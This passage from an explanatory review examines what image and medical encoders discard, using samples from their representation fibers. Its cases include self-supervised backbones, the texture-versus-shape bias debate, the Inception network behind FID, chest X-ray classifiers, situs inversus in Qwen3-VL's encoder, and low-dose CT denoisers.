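Backbone samples varied little, and even the pose and size of an animal stayed the same. Projector samples varied much more, and some showed an animal of a different class.

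Classifier accuracy is consistent with this. On ImageNet, simple classifiers trained on the backbones of four self-supervised models were 69.1% to 74.8% accurate, and those trained on the projectors were 61.2% to 64.9% accurate. A projector can only keep the backbone's information, discard it, or make it harder for a simple classifier to use.

To find out which information the encoders lost, Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph in several ways and generated new samples for each version. The DINO and SimCLR backbones kept the object's scale, the background colours, and whether the picture was in colour or grey, but not a vertical shift of the picture. This may be because these backbones are ResNet-50s, which average their last feature map over all positions, so moving an object changes the average only slightly.

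DINO's projector kept the scale but lost the background colour and the difference between colour and grey. SimCLR's projector kept some of the background. A third method, Barlow Twins, was an exception because its projector samples looked much like its backbone samples, though they were less affected by colour shifts. This projector outputs 8,192 numbers, four times as many as the backbone, so it does not need to compress the backbone's output.

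These comparisons rely on looking at a few samples per image, so they can't measure how often a feature is preserved. They are still convincing evidence that training for invariance doesn't necessarily make the backbone invariant, since the samples turned grey when the query image was made grey.

A later study with a different method also suggests that self-supervised encoders retain colour. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that 50 encoders produced for plain patches of slightly different colours. Small colour changes produced sharper differences in DINOv2, which is self-supervised, than in OpenCLIP models, which learn from captions.

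Their comparison with human colour vision is harder to interpret. For each reference colour, they took 250 colours that people can't tell from it and 250 that they can, then selected the 250 of these 500 that were closest to it in the encoder. The score was the number of colours in both the selected group and the group people can't tell from the reference, divided by the number in either. The best encoder scored about 0.22. But a random selection would share about 125 colours with the second group, which gives 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 is worse than chance, so the published description may not match how they computed the scores. I would put little weight on the ranking.

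### DINOv2 in 2026

Rousselot and colleagues repeated this kind of inspection with DINOv2 in 2026, using guidance instead of a trained generator. The samples preserved the image's orientation and the main object's position, which again shows that the backbone keeps information about properties altered in its training images.

Two differences may explain why this result seems to disagree with the earlier finding that backbones are invariant to vertical shifts. The DINOv2 model is a vision transformer, which receives the position of each image patch as part of its input. Bordes and colleagues also tested shifts directly by moving one photograph, while Rousselot and colleagues looked at what stayed constant across samples.

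The blurred query used in guidance could also contribute to the constant position by leaking information, since even a very blurred image shows where the main object is. Rousselot and colleagues' leakage test on coloured digits did not cover position. But a leak seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because Bordes and colleagues' generator receives only the representation, and its DINO samples also kept pose and size.

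The samples also usually kept the class of the query. ConvNeXt-L, a classifier not used to generate them, ranked the correct ImageNet class in its top five for 81.2% of the samples, compared with 95.6% of the original photographs.

### Networks trained with labels

Bordes and colleagues also sampled a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Its samples varied more than those of the self-supervised backbones but less than those of the projectors. The network kept the scale and the broad colours of the background, but much less of the background's content and the object's style. This makes sense, since classifying a dog's breed doesn't require information about what is behind it.

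However, some of the extra variety may come from the generator. Its samples for this network matched the query's rank less reliably than its samples for the self-supervised networks, so some may show a different background because they are farther from the fiber.

A separate experiment supports the claim that self-supervised backbones store more about the background. Bordes and colleagues took another dog photograph and again removed the numbers that were most often non-zero among the nearest neighbours. The earlier edit had left only a dog's clothes, but this time the generated images still showed the dog, on varied and unnatural backgrounds. When they instead removed the numbers that were least often non-zero, the background stayed the same and the breed changed. They report that such edits work less well for networks trained with labels, because those networks have already removed most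 of the information that isn't needed to identify the class.

The two kinds of network also differed under an adversarial attack that changes each pixel by the same small amount, up or down, to increase the score of a chosen class. Bordes and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each representation and attacked a photograph of a dog to make the classifier predict a lion. For the network trained with labels, samples from the attacked image showed a lion even when a person could hardly see the change. For the self-supervised networks, the samples still showed dogs, sometimes of another breed, until the change became visible.

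In the first case, the attack changed the representation as well as the final label. Bordes and colleagues take this as support for their view that training with labels crowds the images of a class together. But they used a simple one-step attack on a few images, and an attack that takes many small steps might also succeed against the self-supervised networks.

Rombach and colleagues had already used samples to follow an attack through the layers of a ResNet-101 trained with labels. The attack changed the network's classification of an image from Siamese cat, which was correct, to mountain lion. Images decoded from early layers still showed the cat, and the change towards the mountain lion grew with depth. The change was also larger in layers with more invariance, from which Rombach and colleagues conclude that invariance causes the vulnerability. The evidence for a causal link is weak, because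 invariance and the size of the change both increase with depth and would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

### Whether networks see texture or shape

The best-known claim about what image networks ignore is that they recognise texture and make little use of shape. It comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, which people and networks then sorted into 16 categories.

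Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. A ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1%, and the three other networks in the main test chose it in 17.2% to 42.9%. The bias depended on the training images as well as the architecture. The same ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time after it was trained on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, because the repainting makes texture useless for identifying the class.

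Rombach and colleagues sampled the fibers of both versions of ResNet-50, the standard one and the one trained on repainted photographs, using the layer just before the class scores. For ordinary photographs, both networks gave samples of the right class. The standard network's samples for patches of pure texture showed the object the texture belonged to, and its samples for repainted photographs no longer showed the original object. The network trained on repainted photographs gave recognisable samples even for sketches.

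This agrees with the claim of a texture bias, but the generator had been trained only on synthetic, photograph-like images. It may have failed on unusual representations even if they contained the shape, as Bordes and colleagues' generator did with segmentation masks.

### The cue-conflict experiment with guided samples

Rousselot and colleagues tested this again in 2026 using the original cue-conflict images. They sampled the fibers of DINOv2 and of a standard ResNet-50 at its final pooling layer, then labeled the samples with ConvNeXt-L. Like Geirhos and colleagues, they considered only images where the classifier chose exactly one of the shape and texture labels.

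ConvNeXt-L recovered the shape label for 25% of the original images and 35% of the DINOv2 samples. Rousselot and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 favours shape. These figures need careful interpretation because ConvNeXt-L prefers texture. If an encoder copied its input, it would lose no information, but ConvNeXt-L would still choose the shape label only 25% of the time because each image's only fiber sample would be the original image.

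A score of 35% therefore means that the samples made the shape easier to recognise, or the texture harder to recognise, than in the originals. It doesn't measure how much shape DINOv2 keeps. The diffusion prior may have contributed to the score, because it learned from photographs in which shape and texture agree. The samples still looked clearly different from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so neither encoder had discarded all information about the strange textures.

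Rousselot and colleagues found that ResNet-50's texture bias was not yet present in the pooled features. If the network had discarded shape and kept texture by that point, ConvNeXt-L should have chosen the shape less often for the samples than for the originals, but it did not. They conclude that the final layer, which turns the pooled features into class scores, makes little use of the shape information those features still contain.

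This seems to conflict with Rombach and colleagues' samples from the same part of a ResNet-50, in which the original objects were unrecognisable. Both results could hold, because a representation can contain local pieces of a shape without enough to identify the whole object, and Rousselot and colleagues found that ResNet-50 kept structure more locally than DINOv2. Guidance also compares each sample with the target during generation, so it depends less on whether a trained generator can handle unusual representations. However, the guided ResNet-50 samples matched the query only loosely, and were on average 71% as far from it as its nearest neighbour was.

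One could test the explanation by also sampling fibers of the class scores. If the final layer ignores shape, shape should vary much more in those samples than in samples from the pooled features.

### The dispute over the texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict images. The "texture" in these images often includes colours and small shapes, such as parts of an outline. It covers the background as well as the object, which gives it a larger area. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

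*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds that the images separate the two cues imperfectly, and it questions what the usual score can tell us. The score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. A network that gives 200 shape answers and 300 texture answers on 1,000 images gets a score of 40%, and so does one that gives 2 and 3 and fails on the other 995. Rousselot and colleagues' label preference has the same limitation.

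Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid of patches and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with an edge-preserving smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people did the same task.

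The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
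| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept little more than a quarter of its accuracy when image patches were shuffled. Shuffling preserves the texture within each patch, so the network must use more than fine textures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP came closest to people.

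However, the alterations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, shuffling 6 by 6 patches left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling would therefore probably lower accuracy more, and it also creates artificial edges between patches. So the table is good evidence that ResNet-50 needs more than texture, but weaker evidence that it needs local shape more than texture.

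Both sides can also be partly right, because they measure different things. A network can favor texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still not depend on it. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points if the texture fits and 2 points if the shape fits, then chooses the class with the most points. It classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, by 3 to 2. If one removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network still classifies it as a cat, by 2 to 0.

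Rousselot and colleagues' samples fit this middle position. They suggest that ResNet-50's pooled features contain local structure as well as texture, however the final layer uses them. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier studies which found that deep layers contain shape information that classification does not consistently use. I think the claim that these networks can't detect shape is wrong, although they did prefer texture in the original cue-conflict test.

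### What Inception's fibers mean for FID

Rousselot and colleagues sampled Inception's fibers to find out what kinds of change FID misses. The FID of these samples depends heavily on which version of Inception computes it. The version that guided the samples comes with the PyTorch software library, and the other is the original TensorFlow version. The table also gives the scores for samples from DINOv2 fibers, and how often ConvNeXt-L put the query's class among its top five.

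| Images | FID, TensorFlow version | FID, PyTorch version | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | – | 95.62% |
| Unguided samples | 26.21 | – | – |
| Samples from DINOv2 fibers | 28.34 | 29.68 | 81.24% |
| Samples from Inception fibers (PyTorch version) | 33.52 | 3.81 | 51.48% |

The two versions nearly agree on the DINOv2 samples, but the TensorFlow version gives the Inception samples a worse score than the unguided images. The Inception samples' low PyTorch score is expected, because if each sample has nearly the same features as a real photograph, the whole set must have nearly the same feature means and covariances as the photographs.

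Rousselot and colleagues nevertheless judge from the example images and the top-5 accuracy that Inception remains a reasonable choice for FID. The accuracy of 51.48% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but 44 percentage points below the accuracy on real photographs. For almost half of the samples, the classifier's top five predictions do not include the original class.

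The sampling method alone probably doesn't explain Inception's drop in accuracy. The DINOv2 samples came from the same diffusion model and a similar guidance procedure, and their accuracy fell by only 14 points. The Inception samples also weren't much farther from their fibers, at 53% of the nearest neighbour's distance compared with 47% for DINOv2. Most of the remaining 30 points therefore seem to come from something specific to Inception's fibers.

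The samples either show different objects or show the original objects too badly for ConvNeXt-L to recognise. FID compares whole sets of images, so the score should stay the same if as many cats become dogs as dogs become cats. That is harmless when FID is used only to check whether the set looks realistic, but not when a generator is supposed to draw a particular class. Distorted objects would be a more serious problem, because FID is supposed to detect them. The TensorFlow score of 33.52 suggests that at least some samples are distorted.

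One could separate the two cases by asking people to name the objects in the samples and checking which classes Inception predicts. Inception computes its class scores from the same features that FID uses, so it should still predict the original class for samples whose features closely match the original's. If people saw a different object in those samples, Inception's features would not distinguish images with different content.

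An ordinary generator is trained without Inception, so there is no particular reason to expect its errors to follow Inception's fibers, and the close agreement on the DINOv2 samples is reassuring. The risk is greater if developers train or guide a generator with Inception's features and then evaluate it with the same network. They should at least report the FID computed with a second, independent network.

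## What samples have shown about medical image models

### Two chest X-ray classifiers

Rousselot and colleagues trained two classifiers on CheXpert to recognise five findings, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). For the first, they left BiomedCLIP unchanged and trained only a small network, called a head, on its features. For the second, they trained every layer of a ConvNeXt.

Averaged over the five findings, the BiomedCLIP classifier had an AUROC of 0.69 and the ConvNeXt classifier had 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random X-ray with a finding higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. We therefore know before drawing any samples that both classifiers make mistakes, and that the BiomedCLIP one makes many. Samples can also show which changes to an X-ray a classifier fails to respond to.

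### Holding the logits fixed

The representation in this experiment is the list of five logits, so the fibers are very large, and much of the variation within them is harmless. If a sample shows a condition that isn't one of the five findings, that isn't a classifier error, because the classifier wasn't trained to report it.

Holding the features fixed is much stricter than holding the logits fixed. Suppose the features are heart width and chest width, and the head uses only heart width. A 15 cm heart then gets the same logit in a 30 cm chest as in a 24 cm chest. Doctors judge the size of a heart relative to the chest, and the ratios here are 0.5 and 0.63, so only the second heart looks enlarged. The two patients are in the same fiber of the logits but in different fibers of the features, because their chest widths differ.

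A bad sample from the BiomedCLIP classifier may therefore mean only that the head discarded information that BiomedCLIP kept, in which case a better head would solve the problem. To find out which of them lost the information, one would also have to sample the fibers of BiomedCLIP's features.

### Labelling one classifier's samples with the other

Rousselot and colleagues used each classifier to check the other:

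1. Choose test X-rays that both classifiers label correctly.
2. Sample the fibers of one classifier for these X-rays.
3. Label the samples with the other classifier.
4. Count how often both classifiers still give the original label.
5. Repeat with the roles exchanged.

The classifier that supplied the fiber gives a good sample almost the same probabilities as the original, so its label should rarely change. Most disagreements therefore arise because the other classifier changes its label. (The BiomedCLIP samples had very uneven fiber losses, as noted earlier, so some of them may be exceptions.)

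The two classifiers disagreed on many of the samples, although their outputs agreed fairly well on real X-rays. Rousselot and colleagues looked at cases where an X-ray showed no cardiomegaly but the other classifier labelled its sample as having it. In samples from the BiomedCLIP classifier's fibers, the ConvNeXt detected some changes that they consider critical. The BiomedCLIP classifier mostly flagged ConvNeXt samples in which it was unclear what had changed. This would be expected if the ConvNeXt had learned more about hearts, as its higher AUROC suggests. But they don't report that a radiologist read the samples, and someone without that training could mistake a normal heart for an enlarged one.

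They conclude that at least one of the two classifiers has not learned desirable fibers. This is nearly certain, since two different labels for the same image can't both be right. It is harder to say how much of the disagreement reveals a hidden fault.

The test starts from X-rays that both classifiers get right. Suppose the ConvNeXt wrongly flags 15% of normal hearts. The queries exclude those X-rays, but the samples are new images, so the ConvNeXt might flag about 15% of them even if every heart in them is normal. So the right baseline for the disagreement is the error rate on fresh X-rays, not zero.

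The other is that a classifier's output may already express its uncertainty. Suppose it gives an X-ray a 20% probability of cardiomegaly, and its probabilities are well calibrated, so that one in five X-rays with the same output shows an enlarged heart. Those X-rays are also on the fiber, so an exact sampler with a prior that matches the patients should return an enlarged heart in about 20% of its samples. Finding them would add nothing to what we already knew from the classifier's output.

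This suggests a sharper test than counting disagreements. Radiologists could label a random set of samples, and the share with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) could be compared to the probability that the classifier gave the query. If the classifier gave a probability of 1% and the radiologists found cardiomegaly in 30% of the samples, at least one of the classifier, the prior and the sampler would be badly wrong.

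### Why agreement between twins proves little

Rousselot and colleagues repeated the cross-check with two ConvNeXts they had trained in the same way. Models trained in the same way tend to share their fibers, so samples from one usually kept their label when the other classified them.

If the diffusion model had produced broken X-rays, or guidance had added pixel patterns that work on only one set of weights, the twin should often have changed its label too. It usually did not, so a good part of the disagreement between BiomedCLIP and the ConvNeXt probably comes from what the two classifiers have learned.

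However, the twins may well agree because they make the same mistakes. They have the same architecture and learned from the same X-rays and labels. Suppose most patients with enlarged hearts in the training data were too ill to stand and were X-rayed lying down. Both twins could then learn to recognise the posture and ignore the heart. Samples from one twin's fiber would show hearts of all sizes in the same posture, and the other twin would give them all the same label. Because the twins would agree perfectly, the cross-check would not detect this dangerous fault.

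### Models that expect textbook anatomy

The paper's second medical case is situs inversus, a mirror-image reversal of the organs that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 people. In these people, the tip of the heart points right instead of left.

The X-rays came from *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models that answer questions about images can recognise rare anatomy. Its benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, has 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, including X-rays, CT and ultrasound images, and ordinary photographs. The 34 questions are simple, such as how many fingers are on a hand or which side of the patient's body the tip of the heart is on.

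The first version of the study tested 22 models. On average, they answered 74% of questions correctly for typical anatomy and 29% for unusual anatomy. A later version covers 25 models, four of them designed for medicine. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the share of answers for unusual images that would have been right for a typical patient.

| Model | Correct, typical anatomy | Correct, unusual anatomy | Typical answer for an unusual image |
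|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 78.0% | 25.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 83.0% | 27.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 71.0% | 25.0% | 62.1% |

When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, for example, the models counted two separate kidneys in 95% of cases. Within the Qwen3-VL family, a model with over a hundred times as many parameters as another did hardly any better on unusual anatomy. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

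These figures provide little evidence about situs inversus, because only four of the 100 unusual images belong to the question about the tip of the heart. The rest concern other parts of the body.

Wrong answers also don't show which part of a model is responsible. In one experiment, Mayer and colleagues told three models that the image probably showed unusual anatomy, suggested an unusual answer, and asked for a different one only if the image gave direct evidence for it. The suggestion was correct for the unusual images and wrong for the typical ones. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on the unusual images and fell from 80% to 42% on the typical ones. A model that always repeated the suggestion would have scored 100% and 0%, so GPT-5 evidently made some use of the images, but the wording of the prompt had a large effect.

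The gap reversed on questions about treatment. When the correct decision depended on the anatomy in the image, GPT-5 was right for 88.6% of the unusual images and 22.9% of the typical ones. Mayer and colleagues think this is because the models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for the unusual patients. So a language model can get a heart's position wrong, or a treatment right, for reasons unrelated to the vision encoder.

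### The samples with the heart on the left

To find out whether the vision encoder was responsible, Rousselot and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CheXpert to sample the fibers of situs inversus X-rays from Mayer and colleagues for the encoder of "Qwen-2B". The samples they show for one of these X-rays have typical anatomy, with the heart on the left.

To check that the samples were close enough to the fiber, they also sampled the fibers of a few typical CheXpert X-rays, where the fiber loss was about 5.5 ± 3.0. The losses for situs inversus were similar. In the abstract, they write that the encoder puts these patients in the same fiber as patients with typical anatomy. In the body of the paper, they make the weaker claim that the encoder records the heart's position weakly or discards it. I think the evidence supports only the weaker claim, and not very firmly.

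The hearts on the left are not evidence by themselves, because situs inversus is probably so rare in CheXpert that the prior would almost always put the heart on the left anyway.

The low loss matters more, because it means the side of the heart probably has no large effect on the representation. If the encoder recorded the side strongly and the diffusion model could hardly generate a heart on the right, the sampler would return hearts on the left with an unusually high loss.

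It could still have a moderate effect, because moving the heart could account for part of the remaining loss, as the colour of the car did in the earlier example. Rousselot and colleagues don't report the loss between a situs inversus X-ray and its mirrored copy, which would have given some idea of how large the effect is.

They also describe the samples in the figure as selected. This does little to weaken the claim that an image with the heart on the left can come close to the fiber, since one good example is enough to show that. But it hides how often the heart appeared on the right. The prior almost never produces images with the heart on the right, so even a few among the other samples would be strong evidence that the encoder does record the heart's position.

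### Which encoder, and which of its outputs

The name "Qwen-2B" is ambiguous because Qwen models have several generations. It very probably refers to Qwen3-VL 2B, since Rousselot and colleagues state that they used the same encoder as Mayer and colleagues, who used no other Qwen model of this size.

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the 2B and 4B models use the SigLIP2-Large encoder, which has 300 million parameters, while the larger models use a version of SigLIP2 with 400 million. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) confirms this from the released configuration files. It notes that two sizes of Qwen3-VL with the same type of encoder may have different encoder weights, because Qwen's developers trained each encoder jointly with the rest of the model.

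This weakens Rousselot and colleagues' suggestion that the missing position helps explain why the models in Mayer and colleagues' study failed even when the prompt mentioned rare anatomy. Such prompts improved most of the eight models by 5 to 13 percentage points but didn't close the gap. The only Qwen model among the eight was the 235B version, which has the larger encoder. Nobody has reported how the 2B model responds to these prompts.

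Rousselot and colleagues also don't say which layer they used, or whether they averaged the encoder's output over the image. Qwen3-VL's language model receives a separate vector for each small block of the image. Averaging these vectors can lose an object's position. Samples from the average's fiber could therefore show the heart on either side, even though the language model receives the heart's exact position.

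### How close unusual anatomy is in embedding space

Mayer and colleagues examined the encoders of two other models, Qwen3-VL 8B and a medical model with the same architecture, MedMO-8B-Next. They averaged the vectors of all the blocks in each image into one vector of 4,096 numbers, then measured the distances between the averaged vectors of images that belonged to the same question.

For nine of the ten questions with the most images, the closest pair of one typical and one unusual image was closer together than the median pair of typical images. Images grouped mainly by body region, and unusual anatomy was usually near typical anatomy of the same kind.

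Comparing a minimum with a median almost always makes it seem as if the encoders hardly respond to unusual anatomy, even when they do. The heart question has four images of each kind, which gives six pairs of typical images and 16 mixed pairs. Suppose the distances between typical images are spread evenly from 2 to 12, with a median of 7, and a heart on the wrong side adds 2 to every distance. The mixed pairs then range from 4 to 14, and the closest of the 16 will usually be at about 4.6, well below 7, although the encoder responds to the side of the heart every time. Comparing the two medians would be fairer.

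Averaging is a further problem for situs inversus, because the condition is defined by the position of the organs. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may dilute small abnormalities and discard spatial information, and they don't claim to have found the source of the errors. Their distances are compatible with Rousselot and colleagues' explanation but add little support to it, especially as they come from a different encoder.

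### A test that would decide

The rarity of situs inversus is easy to overcome, because a mirrored chest X-ray looks much like an X-ray of a patient with reversed organs. One could settle the question as follows:

1. Mirror a random half of the CheXpert images, after removing any letters that mark the left or right side, and train the diffusion model on the result. The prior then contains equal numbers of hearts on both sides.
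2. Take the vectors that the language model receives, without averaging them, as the representation.
3. Choose many new X-rays, and use both the original and the mirrored version of each as queries.
4. Draw the same number of samples from every fiber, discard those with a large loss, and count the hearts on each side.
5. Train a simple classifier to tell original from mirrored X-rays by their representations, and test it on other patients.

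| Measurement | Encoder ignores the heart's side | Encoder records it clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with the heart on the right, original queries | about 50% | about 0% |
| Samples with the heart on the right, mirrored queries | about 50% | about 100% |
| Accuracy of the simple classifier | about 50% | about 100% |

If the samples split evenly but the classifier still succeeded, the encoder would record the position weakly. The real situs inversus X-rays should serve as a final check, since mirroring also reverses small details of the scan unrelated to the organs.

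The test is affordable. The diffusion model for X-rays is small, and mirrored images cost nothing to make.

### What CT denoisers remove

A fiber can also consist of images that a program turns into the same picture. A CT scanner computes slices through the body from X-rays taken at many angles. A lower radiation dose is safer for the patient but makes the slices noisy, so researchers train networks to remove the noise. Here the representation is the cleaned slice, and its fiber contains every noisy slice that the network turns into that cleaned slice.

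A denoising network has to ignore some differences between images to remove noise, but it may also ignore anatomy. Suppose it replaces each group of four neighbouring pixels with their average. The values 8, 13, 9 and 10 are plain noise around 10, while 5, 5, 25 and 5 contain a bright spot, but both groups average 10. The spot disappears, and a reader can't tell from the cleaned slice alone that it was there.

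Eulig, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing and analyzing the invariances of low‐dose CT image denoising networks*, sampled the fibers of four denoisers. They used 50 chest scans with noise simulated to match 10% of the normal dose, and drew 100 samples for each of 1,000 small sections of the test patients' scans.

Eulig and colleagues used the method of Rombach and colleagues, which combines an autoencoder with an invertible network, but changed the autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder lost fine details of the scans and sometimes removed or invented anatomical structures, which would have looked like invariances of the denoiser. They gave the cleaned slice to both halves of the autoencoder as an extra input. The code then had to hold only what the cleaned slice lacked, and the reconstructions became much more accurate.

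The samples differed mainly in the strength and pattern of the noise, as they should. But the noise made it hard to see whether anything else had changed, so Eulig and colleagues compared each sample with the original scan in two other representations that respond more to anatomy than to noise. One came from an ordinary autoencoder. The other came from a network they trained to place samples from the same section close together and samples from different sections far apart.

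For all four denoisers, when the sections were sorted by similarity, the samples at the top of the list differed from the original almost only in their noise. At the bottom, anatomical structures had changed as well.

The average similarity was high, between 0.976 and 0.979 on a scale where 1 means identical direction in the autoencoder's representation, so large changes of anatomy seem uncommon. RED-CNN had the most invariance on most of the comparisons, though by a small margin. It also had the best scores on the three usual measures of image quality, including the lowest average error, so a developer who chose a denoiser by those scores would have picked the most invariant one. Eulig and colleagues point out that such scores don't agree well with human readers' ratings.

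Some of the anatomical changes may come from the sampling, since samples with altered anatomy might lie somewhat off the fiber. Eulig and colleagues compare the denoisers with three measures, but none of them involves denoising the samples and checking that the result matches the original denoised slice. This check would take one pass through the denoiser per sample and would show which of the changes the denoiser removes.

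If the changes are real, they matter because a doctor may base a diagnosis on the cleaned slice. When the denoiser removes a small structure as noise, it leaves no blur or other sign that something is missing. Measures of a network's confidence may not help, because Eulig and colleagues note that a network can be confident in its output and still ignore part of the input. A doctor who suspects something is missing would have to go back to the noisy slice or order another scan at a higher dose.
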